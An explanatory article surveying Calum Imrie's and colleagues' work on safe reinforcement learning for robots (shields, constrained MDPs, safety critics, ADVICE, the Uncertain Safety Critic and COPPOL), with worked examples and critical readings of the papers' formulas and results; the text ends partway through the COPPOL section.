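# Calum Imrie's research on safe reinforcement learning for robots

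## Who Calum Imrie is and why learning robots are hard to keep safe

Calum Imrie is a robotics researcher at the University of York, in England, who studies how to make autonomous systems safe and how to show that they are. Much of his recent work concerns reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that scores well. In July 2026 the university's *Staff Spotlight Dr Calum Imrie* (2026) listed him as a Research Associate at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a partnership between the university and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. He joined the team in 2021, after a PhD at Edinburgh on swarm robotics, in which many simple robots produce useful group behaviour through local interactions. The earliest entries in the bibliography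 *Calum Imrie* cover swarms and robot control. From 2022 the titles turn to controllers that depend on neural-network perception and to verification, the mathematical checking of a system against stated requirements, and safe RL first appears in 2024. By mid-2026 he was also working on autonomous ships and, with the company DNV, on AI in the energy sector.

Imrie is first author of *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), which describes AMLAS-RL, a method for building a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. He is the fourth of four authors on three other RL papers, with Daniel Bethell as first author. *Safe Reinforcement Learning In Black-Box Environments Via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) introduced ADVICE, which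 learns from a robot's own collisions which actions to block. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, describes the Uncertain Safety Critic, which ties a robot's caution to the uncertainty in its risk estimates. The preprint *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (2025) describes COPPOL, which plans around hazards using calibrated hazard maps. Imrie was also one of three research associates on AID, a project on robotic arms for nuclear gloveboxes that Imrie and Stefanakos (2025) describe in *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*.

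### How a robot learns a route

In their AMLAS-RL example, Imrie and colleagues use a small robot that has to cross a room to a goal without hitting anything. It has two driven wheels and three rings of 16 range sensors, one ring for the goal, one for unsafe zones and one for obstacles.

At each timestep the robot is in some *state*, which in this example means its 48 sensor readings. It takes an *action*, a pair of wheel speeds between −1 and 1. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a *reward*, a single number. The main part of the reward in this example is

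$$r_t = (D_{t-1} - D_t)\,\beta$$

where $D_t$ is the distance to the goal at time $t$ and $\beta$ is a scaling constant, so that the robot earns by approaching and loses by retreating. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps states to actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network.

The standard model of all this is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

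$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of its face value.

ADVICE and AMLAS-RL both use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions such as wheel speeds. One network, the critic, learns to predict the return from taking an action in a given state. A second network, the actor, learns to choose actions with high predicted returns.

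If the designers knew $P$, they could compute a good policy in advance. RL is for cases where they don't, and the robot has to learn what an action does by taking it. For example, a robot that starts with no knowledge of pillars learns about them by driving into them.

### Crashing while learning, and crashing afterwards

Learning robots pose two safety problems, and solving one does not necessarily solve the other. Safe exploration means limiting harm while the robot is still learning. Assurance means showing that the finished policy is safe enough before anyone relies on it.

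Ji, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) that researchers typically train RL controllers mostly or entirely in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. They expect a shift towards training in the real world, because some of its complexities are hard to simulate. Simulation makes exploration safe, but somebody still has to show that the resulting policy will behave in a real room, and testing alone gets expensive quickly. To be 95% confident that the collision rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 test runs in a row without a collision, and even then the conclusion covers only conditions like those of the tests.

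A robot can also train safely and still end up with an unsafe policy. It might learn on a real floor with little damage because a supervising component kept overriding it, which is poor evidence of what the policy would do on its own. Imrie and colleagues criticize safe RL methods more broadly for putting safety constraints into the learning without providing systematic assurance over the whole life of the learned component.

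Most of the technical literature is about the learning process. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) sort this literature by whether designers shape the reward, add a separate cost with a limit, or block unsafe actions as the robot runs.

### Penalties and cost limits

The simplest change is to reduce the reward whenever the robot does something dangerous. Imrie and colleagues deduct 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle, so a hundred timesteps in unsafe zones carry the same penalty as one collision. (Read literally, their printed formula would reward the robot for crashing, because it subtracts a negative number, but the text makes clear that they mean a deduction.) Any set of penalties determines how much one danger counts relative to another, whether or not the designers thought about it.

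An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows what follows. Suppose a fast route to the goal is worth 10 and ends in a collision 10% of the time, while a slow route is worth 8 and ends in a collision 1% of the time. With a collision penalty of $p$, the expected scores are

$$\text{fast: } 10 - 0.10\,p \qquad\qquad \text{slow: } 8 - 0.01\,p.$$

The slow route wins only if $0.09\,p > 2$, which means a penalty above about 22. With a penalty of 10, the fast route still leads by 9 to 7.9, and a perfectly trained robot will go on colliding in one run out of ten. If deliveries became more urgent and the fast route were worth 12, the break-even penalty would double to about 44, and a penalty of 30 would no longer keep the robot on the slow route. How often the robot collides therefore depends on everything else in the reward as well as the penalty.

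Designers who want a limit can write one down. A constrained MDP has a second signal, the cost, and a threshold $b$ for its expected total. In the form that Ji and colleagues give, reduced here to a single cost $c$, the task is to maximise $J_R(\pi)$ subject to

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le b.$$

The usual way to solve this is with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which folds the limit back into one objective:

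$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - b\bigr).$$

Here $\lambda$ serves as the collision penalty, except that training raises it while the measured cost is above $b$ and lowers it while the cost is below $b$.

In the two-route example, suppose each collision counts as 1 towards a limit of 0.05 per run, with no discounting. When $\lambda$ is zero, the robot takes the fast route and exceeds the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 22, the robot switches to the slow route and the collision rate falls to 1%. $\lambda$ then falls until the fast route looks better again. The best policy within the limit is a mixture that takes the fast route in four runs out of nine, which collides in exactly 5% of runs and earns an average reward of 8.89. Training can swing back and forth around that mixture, and if the robot is learning on a real floor, each swing towards the fast route causes real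 collisions.

So the multiplier turns a penalty into a limit, but a weak one. The limit applies to an average over many runs, so a policy that wrecks one robot in twenty can satisfy it. It also applies only to the policy that training is meant to produce, so the policies tried along the way can break it freely. Bethell and colleagues also object in the ADVICE paper that Lagrangian methods need an explicit cost signal at every timestep, which many environments do not supply.

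### Shields

A shield is a component that stops the robot from carrying out an action judged unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put it. A "preemptive" shield, which later papers call a pre-shield, acts before the learner chooses and gives it a list of safe actions. A "post-posed" shield, or post-shield, acts after the learner chooses and replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

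Pre-shielding suits learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions. It is less suited to wheel speeds, which vary continuously and can't be listed. Post-shielding, which ADVICE uses, works with almost any algorithm, but Koenighofer and colleagues point out that careless use can harm learning. Overwriting actions can slow exploration, and the learner learns something false if it credits the reward to the action it proposed instead of the different one the robot carried out. They address the second problem by crediting the action the robot carried out.

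In the classical version, the shield comes with a proof of safety. Koenighofer and colleagues explain the computation with the example of a delivery drone on a grid, where wind can push the drone off course. The algorithm first marks the cells that contain buildings. It then marks every cell from which the wind could carry the drone into a marked cell whatever the drone does, and repeats this step until there are no new cells to mark. The shield permits only actions that keep the drone out of marked cells, however the wind blows. If the model is right, the drone never hits a building, even when it has just started learning.

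Such worst-case reasoning often forbids too much, so there is also a probabilistic version. It counts an action as safe if the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps afterwards is at most some threshold $\varepsilon$. This assumes that the robot behaves as safely as it can from then on, which it may not do. Koenighofer and colleagues give a small example in which taking a risky action once keeps the total risk under 0.1. The shield permits that action at every step because a safe continuation still exists, but a robot that takes it every time exceeds the limit. A probabilistic shield of this kind therefore doesn't guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit.

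The larger difficulty is building the model, because somebody has to write down the states and what each action can lead to. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Recent tools have made modelling easier in some settings. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the formal model of a grid world with one function call, so the user never has to write or read it. This works because the rules of the grid world already exist as code. No such code exists for a robot in an unfamiliar building, so ADVICE tries to learn a shield from experience instead, though a learned shield does not come with a proof of safety.

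A shield also requires the robot's current state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) relaxes that requirement, with a case study of a system that guides aircraft along taxiways using neural-network perception. Its shield uses a set of possible states that contains the true state with a probability the user specifies. The shield still needs an MDP of the system, which connects Imrie's work on safe control to his work on verification.

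### Safety critics

Without a model, the robot can try to learn the danger itself. A safety critic is a second critic network, trained on costs instead of rewards. Its output $Q_C(s,a)$ estimates the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. Training pushes each estimate towards the cost just observed plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

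$$Q_C(s_t, a_t) \;\leftarrow\; c_t + \gamma\, Q_C\bigl(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1})\bigr).$$

Repeated updates carry the cost of a collision back to the states before it. If a collision costs 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a state from which the robot is certain to crash ten steps later gets a value of about 0.35, and one five steps from the crash gets about 0.59. The estimate therefore rises as the robot nears the pillar, whereas the raw cost signal stays at zero until contact. In Lagrangian training, the actor uses the slope of the estimate to adjust its wheel speeds in the direction that reduces the danger. A designer can also use the estimate as a filter, rejecting any action for which it is too high.

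All of this depends on a good estimate, but collisions are rare, and a critic trained on few of them may score a dangerous action as harmless. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deals with this by deliberately overestimating the probability of failure. An extra term in training raises the estimates for actions the current policy would take and lowers them for actions in the recorded data, so unfamiliar behaviour is rated as risky until new data shows otherwise. Bethell and colleagues write in *Safe But Not Sorry* that this upward bias can inflate or flatten the whole cost landscape. If every action is rated about equally dangerous, the actor has no gradient to follow and learning stalls.

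### The simulated test ground

ADVICE, the Uncertain Safety Critic and AMLAS-RL all use Safety Gymnasium, a public benchmark that Ji and colleagues built on the MuJoCo physics simulator. Its robots include a "car" with two driven rear wheels and a free-rolling front wheel, and its tasks include reaching a goal and pressing the right button. Hazards are areas where the robot incurs a cost for as long as it stays inside. Pillars are solid obstacles, and vases are fragile objects that the robot should not touch. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation, the first constrained level of the goal task has eight hazards and one vase, and the vase carries no cost. The AMLAS-RL room also has eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, but hitting the obstacle ends the mission.

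The simulated range sensors make the robot's task easier than real ones would. A real laser scanner returns the distance to whatever the beam hits, and other software has to work out what the object is. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* documentation, each simulated ring detects only one class of object, so a reading on the vase ring can only come from a vase. In the simpler "pseudo" mode, the simulator doesn't trace a beam. It goes through the list of objects of that class, checks which are in range and fills in the matching readings. Like a real robot, the simulated one senses only its surroundings, not the whole map. But it never mistakes a hazard for clear floor, and a policy can avoid hazards in this simulator without having to recognise them.

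## A shield learned from the robot's own collisions

ADVICE (Adaptive Shielding with a Contrastive Autoencoder) is a shield for robots whose designers have no model of the environment. For the first 1,000 episodes (attempts at the task), an ordinary DDPG controller learns without protection, and the robot can crash while the software records its states and actions. ADVICE then builds a shield from these records and keeps it on for the rest of training. Bethell and colleagues presented the method at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Bologna in October 2025. Their first preprint, from May 2024, had three tasks, and the later version increased this to five and added a theoretical analysis.

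### Turning collisions into a map

Each example pairs a recorded state with the action the robot took in it. ADVICE labels an example unsafe if the action led straight to a collision, and safe if the action led straight to the goal or was the first of its episode. It treats all other examples as inconclusive and ignores them in training. Only the first and last actions of an episode can be labelled safe or unsafe, so 1,000 episodes yield at most 2,000 usable examples, even though a single episode of a goal task can run for 1,000 timesteps.

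These labels are easy to collect, because the robot only has to register that it has crashed or arrived, but they are crude. A full-speed crash into a pillar may become unavoidable several timesteps before impact, yet only the car's last action counts as unsafe. The first action of an episode counts as safe even if it points the car at the pillar. ADVICE therefore has to detect earlier danger by its resemblance to the final moment before a crash.

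ADVICE measures resemblance by training an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input in a narrow middle layer and then approximately reconstructs it. In the simplest goal task, each example consists of 34 numbers: 16 range readings for the goal, 16 for obstacles and two wheel commands. The middle layer has only two units, so it reduces each example to a point on a plane.

An ordinary autoencoder would put the points wherever made reconstruction easiest. ADVICE adds contrastive learning, which takes examples two at a time and moves their points together if the labels match and apart if they don't. For two points at a distance $d$, the contrastive loss is

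$$L = y\,d + (1-y)\,\max(0,\; m-d)$$

where $y$ is 1 for matching labels and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is a margin that the designers choose. With a margin of 1, two unsafe examples at a distance of 0.3 add 0.3 to the loss, and training pulls them closer. A safe and an unsafe example at the same distance add 0.7, and training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 1, after which they add nothing. From 2,000 labelled examples ADVICE can form almost two million such pairs. That gives the network plenty to train on, although the pairs only recombine the same 2,000 moments and add no new situations.

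### Five neighbours and a vote

ADVICE is a post-shield, so it checks each action after the controller proposes it. The encoder places the current state and the proposed action on the map, and ADVICE finds the five nearest labelled points. If at least $K$ of them are safe, the action goes ahead. The default $K$ is 4. Bethell and colleagues rule out values below 3, which could let an action through when most of its neighbours were unsafe.

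If the action fails the vote, ADVICE divides the range of each wheel command into steps and considers every combination. Eleven speeds per wheel, for example, would make 121 candidates. ADVICE drops the candidates that fail the same vote and picks the remaining one with the highest return predicted by the DDPG critic. The controller then learns from the action the robot carried out.

If no candidate passes, the robot carries out the original action, on the reasoning that when nothing looks safe, the controller may as well take the action with the highest expected reward. This rules out a hard safety guarantee, because the shield doesn't intervene when it classifies every candidate as unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents software that handles this case differently. When no action meets the risk threshold, its pre-shield permits only the actions with the lowest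 computed risk. ADVICE could similarly choose the candidate with the most safe neighbours, or simply brake.

The fallback matters a lot if the map mostly reflects the robot's position. All the unsafe examples come from right beside an obstacle, whereas many of the safe ones come from starting positions. An encoder could therefore separate the two groups quite well using distance to the obstacle, with little use of the wheel commands. Every candidate action near an obstacle would then fail, and the original action would go through.

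### When the shield tightens

After each episode, ADVICE compares the recent rate of violations with a longer-run rate and adjusts $K$. Let $\mu_r$ be the share of the last $h_r$ episodes that ended in a violation, and $\mu_d$ the share over a longer window of $h_d$ episodes. With $\sigma_d = \sqrt{\mu_d(1-\mu_d)}$, the printed rule is

$$K \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min(K+1,\,5) & \text{if } \mu_r > \mu_d + \sigma_d \\ \max(K-1,\,3) & \text{if } \mu_r < \mu_d - \sigma_d \\ K & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

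Suppose the windows are 25 and 3 episodes long, and 5 of the last 25 episodes ended in a collision. Then $\mu_d$ is 0.2 and $\sigma_d$ is 0.4, so the thresholds are 0.6 and −0.2. If two of the last three episodes ended in a collision, the recent rate is 0.67 and $K$ rises. But $K$ can't fall, because a violation rate can't be negative.

The lower threshold is above zero only when $\mu_d$ exceeds one half. Read literally, the rule therefore lets the shield relax only after a stretch in which most episodes ended in collisions. This contradicts the paper's description, in which $K$ should fall when the robot has been behaving safely.

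The strict inequality is probably a slip. In the paper's example run, with windows of 10 and 2, a crash at episode 1553 raises $K$. $K$ falls at episode 1564 because, according to the paper, the recent rate is *equal* to the lower threshold. By then the crash has dropped out of the ten-episode window, so both are zero. The working rule seems to be "less than or equal to", which lowers $K$ once every episode in the longer window is free of violations. Another result supports this reading: with the same two windows, $K$ changed about 116 times in 1,000 episodes, which could hardly happen if $K$ fell only when most episodes were ending in collisions.

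Imrie and colleagues derive theoretical bounds on regret, the accumulated shortfall against the best possible choices, and conclude that an adaptive $K$ does better in the long run. Their experiments showed less benefit. On the goal task with randomly placed obstacles, they tried six combinations of window lengths and counted between 50 and 58 violations per 1,000 episodes on average, with a spread of 5 to 10 within each setting. With windows of 10 and 4, $K$ barely moved and stayed at 3, the loosest setting, for about 950 consecutive episodes. That version had about 55 violations, against about 50 for the version whose $K$ changed 116 times. They conclude that the window lengths have little effect on the violation rate. In a separate test, a higher fixed $K$ did reduce violations and only slightly reduced reward, so the threshold matters even if adjusting it automatically achieves little.

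### Results after the first thousand episodes

The experiments use the simulated car in five Safety Gymnasium tasks. The obstacles stay in the same places in one goal task and are moved every episode in another. In the other three tasks, the car presses buttons, circles inside a zone with obstacles, or completes a constrained version of the goal task. A collision ends the episode, to represent a wrecked robot. Bethell and colleagues compared ADVICE with five other methods, including plain DDPG, DDPG with a Lagrange multiplier, and a tabular shield, and trained each method five times. They report about 50% fewer violations than existing safe-exploration methods, with a competitive reward.

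Part of the remaining gap in reward comes from the time limit on each episode. The shielded car learns to take longer routes around obstacles and sometimes runs out of time. When the researchers doubled the maximum episode length on the randomised goal task, ADVICE reached the goal more often and its reward came much closer to that of the other methods. The longer routes would still be a drawback for a robot that has to finish quickly. The same team's later Uncertain Safety Critic is designed to avoid unnecessary caution of this kind.

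The shield also steps in less often as training goes on. The authors take this as a sign that the controller adapts to the shield's definition of safety, but the decline doesn't show that the controller would be safe without the shield.

The tabular shield was a weak baseline. It stores each state and action that led to a crash, with every number rounded to one decimal place, and blocks exact repeats. With 32 range readings between 0 and 1, there are about $2 \times 10^{33}$ possible rounded states before counting the wheel commands. The table never matched anything in any of the tasks where the authors plotted its activity, so in practice this baseline was plain DDPG. This shows why a shield for such a robot has to generalise, but beating the baseline is no additional evidence that ADVICE works.

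A bigger question is whether to count collisions from the start of training. The main plots begin at episode 1,000 and reset every method's total to zero. This isolates the effect of the shield but leaves out the collisions ADVICE needed to build it. Suppose two methods each cause 300 violations in the first 1,000 episodes, and in the next 1,000 the unshielded method causes 200 while the shielded one causes 100. The shield has halved violations since it came on, but has reduced the overall total by only a fifth. If those rates continued, the overall reduction would get closer to a half as training went on.

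The full plots, in Appendix C, include the unshielded phase. During that phase ADVICE is plain DDPG, whereas the Lagrangian method can start penalising collisions from the first episode. The authors reply that ADVICE still finishes with fewer total violations than the Lagrangian baseline. Comparing totals is fairer, and it shows a smaller advantage for ADVICE than the headline figure suggests.

Switching the shield on earlier doesn't solve the problem. The researchers tried several starting points and compared the 1,000 episodes after each. With an earlier start, the car has fewer collisions before the shield is on, but the autoencoder has less data to learn from, so the shield prevents fewer violations and the car reaches fewer goals than with a later start.

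On a real floor, 1,000 unprotected episodes are practical only if the robot is cheap or very well padded. A team could instead run the first phase in a simulator and use the shield for training in the real world. The map would then have to work with real range readings instead of the simulator's error-free ones. Even a working shield allows a good deal of damage. The window-length test had 50 to 58 violations, so about one episode in twenty still went wrong.

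The shield also makes training slower. On a cluster with two Nvidia H100 processors, one training run took 12 to 24 hours with ADVICE and 3 to 5 hours with the other methods. On the randomised goal task, a run took 24 hours with ADVICE and 4 with the others. The paper lists the longer training time as a limitation, along with the slow start and poorer suitability for moving obstacles. Moving obstacles are naturally hard for a shield that evaluates one set of range readings at a time, because a single set shows where an obstacle is but not where it is heading.

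### A bound on the shield's mistakes

The theoretical analysis opens with a theorem about classification. It states that the probability of misclassifying a new example is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin that separates safe from unsafe points on the map, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of Gaussian noise in the positions of the points. If the margin is three times $\sigma$, the bound is about 0.011, or roughly one mistake in 90.

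This is a standard bound on how often a Gaussian variable exceeds a given value. Using it here assumes that the encoder puts each example in the right region and that only random scatter can carry it across the gap. But an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles can cause the encoder to put a dangerous example deep inside the safe region. The Gaussian assumption does not cover this error, which is the one a designer should worry about most.

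The margin is also likely to be too large, because it is calculated from the same examples that training repeatedly pushed apart. New examples will probably lie closer to the boundary. Collisions held out of the training data would give a more realistic value of $\gamma$.

The bound may also use too small a variance. The vote depends on the distance between a new point and the stored points, and if every point carries independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between two of them has variance $2\sigma^2$. The bound then becomes $\exp(-\gamma^2/4\sigma^2)$. For a margin of three $\sigma$, this raises it from 0.011 to 0.105, almost ten times the printed value. The printed version would hold if only one of the two points were noisy, or if $\sigma^2$ already stood for the variance of the difference.

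Even the smaller number, 0.011, applies to a single decision, so an episode of 1,000 timesteps could contain about 11 misclassifications. Most would do no harm, since a wrong vote on open floor doesn't cause a crash. We can therefore infer very little from the theorem about how often the robot will crash, and the measured violations are much better evidence.

### What a model of the environment buys

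A shield computed from a model can protect the robot from its first step. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers strict formal safety guarantees during and after learning, provided that the system has a finite number of states and the designers know how each action affects the chance of reaching an unsafe state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* includes a small experiment in which a simulated agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. Shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept the number of falls small during training. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in. The software works through an explicit list of states, so it is restricted to small problems and can't handle a car with 32 continuous range readings.

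Work from 2026 reduces how much the designers have to know in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a list of states and the possible transitions between them, but estimates their probabilities from experience. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model contains a set of possible values for each uncertain probability, and a policy counts as safe only if it meets the safety threshold under the worst of them. Combined with a suitable sampling method, this guarantees safety with high confidence, and the robot earns more reward as it collects more samples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) makes the general point that absolute guarantees require strong prior knowledge, such as the exact dynamics, while a learned model can support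 probabilistic guarantees.

ADVICE assumes much less than any of these, but it was not the first shield to work without being given a model. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, built an approximate model during training by merging situations that had led to similar outcomes. Their shield can therefore block an action the robot has never tried, if it resembles one that went badly. It permits actions about which it has no evidence, because forbidding everything unfamiliar would stop the robot from learning. Their model uses a finite set of inputs and outputs, whereas ADVICE can work with many continuous sensor readings and continuous actions. Neither shield can prevent the first collision of its kind, because until the robot hits something, its data contain no sign that pillars are worse than open floor. To prevent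 that collision, somebody has to supply the knowledge beforehand.

Two newer methods use a safety critic to try to get a guarantee without a model. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible and hands control to it when the critic's risk estimate is too high. Its model-free mode has a convergence guarantee, which covers the end result of learning but not the first hundred episodes. *ProSh* (2025) has a formal guarantee during training, but the theory covers deterministic environments and depends on how accurately a backup critic estimates risk. This dependence is a weakness early in training, and the paper suggests addressing it in future work with a safety margin that changes with the critic's accuracy.

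## Using uncertainty to decide where a robot should be cautious

ADVICE applies a single voting rule everywhere, even in places where it has little data. In two papers first released in October 2025, the same four researchers made a robot's caution depend on uncertainty. The Uncertain Safety Critic deals with uncertainty about how dangerous an action is, and COPPOL with uncertainty about what a camera has seen.

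### How too much caution hides the danger

A safety critic helps the actor because its estimates differ between actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is approaching a pillar. Its true future cost is 0.1 if it steers left and 0.9 if it steers right, and steering right earns 0.1 more reward. With a Lagrange multiplier of 1, steering left scores 0.7 higher. If an overcautious critic instead estimates the costs as 0.90 and 0.95, steering right scores 0.05 higher, and the car heads for the pillar even though the critic has overestimated both costs.

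The critic causes problems when it adds most to the estimates for safe but unfamiliar actions, because this shrinks the differences in estimated cost between actions. Adding the same amount to every estimate would do no harm. A multiplier above 2 would make left the preferred action again, but it would also magnify every other error in the estimates.

Overestimating risk still has a theoretical justification. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* bounds the expected probability of failure after each policy update, and this bound falls as the critic's overestimate grows. The method also uses the critic to choose actions, drawing 100 candidates from the current policy and carrying out the one with the lowest estimated risk. In five simulated robot domains, it cut catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

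### Caution where the data run out

Bethell and colleagues keep the idea of a pessimistic critic but vary the pessimism from one sample to the next. They measure uncertainty by how strongly a sample could change the critic. Let $g$ be the gradient of the estimate $Q_C(s,a)$ with respect to the network's weights, which records how much the estimate would move if each weight changed slightly. The uncertainty score is

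$$u(s,a) = g^\top \Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i g_i^\top + \delta I\Bigr)^{-1} g$$

where the sum runs over a batch of $B$ recorded samples and $\delta I$ is a small term that keeps the matrix invertible.

Suppose a critic has only two weights and $\delta$ is 1. In a batch of 100 samples, 99 depend only on the first weight and one depends only on the second, each with a gradient of 1. Each of the 99 samples scores 1/100. The remaining sample scores 1/2 because no other sample in the batch constrains the second weight.

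The score then sets the weight of the caution term:

$$\tilde u = \log(1+u) \times \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } Q_C(s,a) \text{ is above the batch average} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The common sample gets a weight of about 0.01 if its predicted cost is below average. The rare one gets 0.41, or 0.81 if its predicted cost is above average. Uncertainty therefore affects the weight more than predicted cost does. This is sensible because the doubling relies on the same cost estimates that the method is trying to correct. If the critic has scored an unfamiliar danger as harmless, it still gets extra weight, but that weight isn't doubled.

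The score depends on where the data lie, not on whether the predicted costs are correct, so a critic that is wrong about a well-sampled area will still look certain there.

The new training objective adds the weighted caution term to the usual squared error:

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\bigl(Q_C(s,a) - c - \gamma Q_C(s',\pi(s'))\bigr)^2 + \tfrac12\,\tilde u\,\Bigl(\log\sum_{a'} e^{z(s,a')} - z(s,a)\Bigr)\right]$$

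Here $z$ is the estimated cost after subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, and the $a'$ are randomly drawn actions. (The outer brackets in the second term are missing from the printed formula, but without them the weight would apply to only half of the comparison.)

The second term may be printed with the wrong sign. Training minimises $L_C$, so the term lowers the estimated cost of the random actions and raises that of the recorded one, whereas the 2020 critic does the reverse. The printed form matches the original technique for *rewards*, where lowering the value of untried actions is cautious. For costs, it makes untried actions look safer. The team's public code would show which version produced the results.

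After each update, a refinement step picks the most uncertain samples and gives each an artificial cost, interpolated from nearby samples with low uncertainty. It then adjusts the critic's estimates towards these costs, while limiting how far they can shift. Interpolation is reasonable on open floor, where cost changes gradually. It is riskier at the edge of a hazard, where the nearby low-uncertainty samples may all be on the safe side. The step also lowers the uncertainty score without any new observations.

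### Better slopes, slightly fewer violations

Bethell and colleagues compared plain DDPG with three kinds of safety critic on six simulated tasks: four with the Safety Gymnasium car, one with a seven-jointed robot arm (FetchReach) and one with a running robot under a speed limit (HalfCheetah). Each cell gives the average reward per episode, then the average cost.

| Task | Cost limit | DDPG | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
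|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
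| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The paper's main claim is that its method reduces violations by about 40%. The two button tasks show reductions of 37% and 39%, but these are relative to DDPG, which has no safety mechanism. Compared with the conservative critic, the new method's cost is 3% to 7% lower on three of the car tasks and 8% higher on the fourth, and these differences are well within the reported spreads. Its advantage over the conservative critic is clearer in reward, which is 16% and 19% higher on the button tasks. So the method mostly recovers performance lost with the conservative critic, at a similar level of safety.

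It also exceeds the cost limit on four of the six tasks, though only slightly on CarGoal2. A designer who needs the limit to hold would have to reject those policies.

The refinement step improves safety but sometimes lowers the reward. Without it, the average cost on CarButton2 rises from 6.32 to 8.02. On HalfCheetah, the cost rises from 0.20 to 0.62, but the reward also rises, from 3.76 to 6.64.

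For CarGoal2, the researchers also compared each critic's map of danger with the true one. The mean squared error in the slope was 0.58 for the standard critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for the new one. This is good evidence that blanket pessimism distorts the slope. The conservative critic was the best at telling safe places from unsafe ones, with a contrast error of 0.04 against 0.08 for the new critic, but its slope was a poor guide for the actor in moving between them.

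On that same task, the new critic's slope error was 95% lower than the conservative critic's, but the car drove only slightly better, with 4% lower cost and 2% higher reward. Either the car didn't need an accurate slope to learn this task, or something else was limiting its performance.

### From a satellite image to a route

Even a perfect critic can only rate the state it receives, so if the perception software labels a crater as flat ground, a critic that relies on those labels has no basis for rating it as dangerous. *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACM Symposium on Applied Computing in March 2026, addresses this problem with COPPOL. Its motivating example is a rover that plans its route on an overhead image of the terrain.

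A U-Net, a neural network that labels images pixel by pixel, gives each pixel a probability of being hazardous. COPPOL marks a pixel as a hazard if this probability is at least $1-\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ marks more ground. It sets this threshold by conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to put a guaranteed limit on a model's errors. Such thresholds are usually set by hand or by tuning.

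The particular rule comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It requires $N$ calibration images with known hazards, which the network has not trained on. For each image, the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ is the share of true hazard pixels that the map misses, or zero if the image has no hazards. The rule chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_N(\lambda) + 1}{N+1} \le \alpha$$

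where $\alpha$ is the miss rate that the designers will accept. The extra 1 stands for the next image, on the pessimistic assumption that the map will miss every hazard in it.

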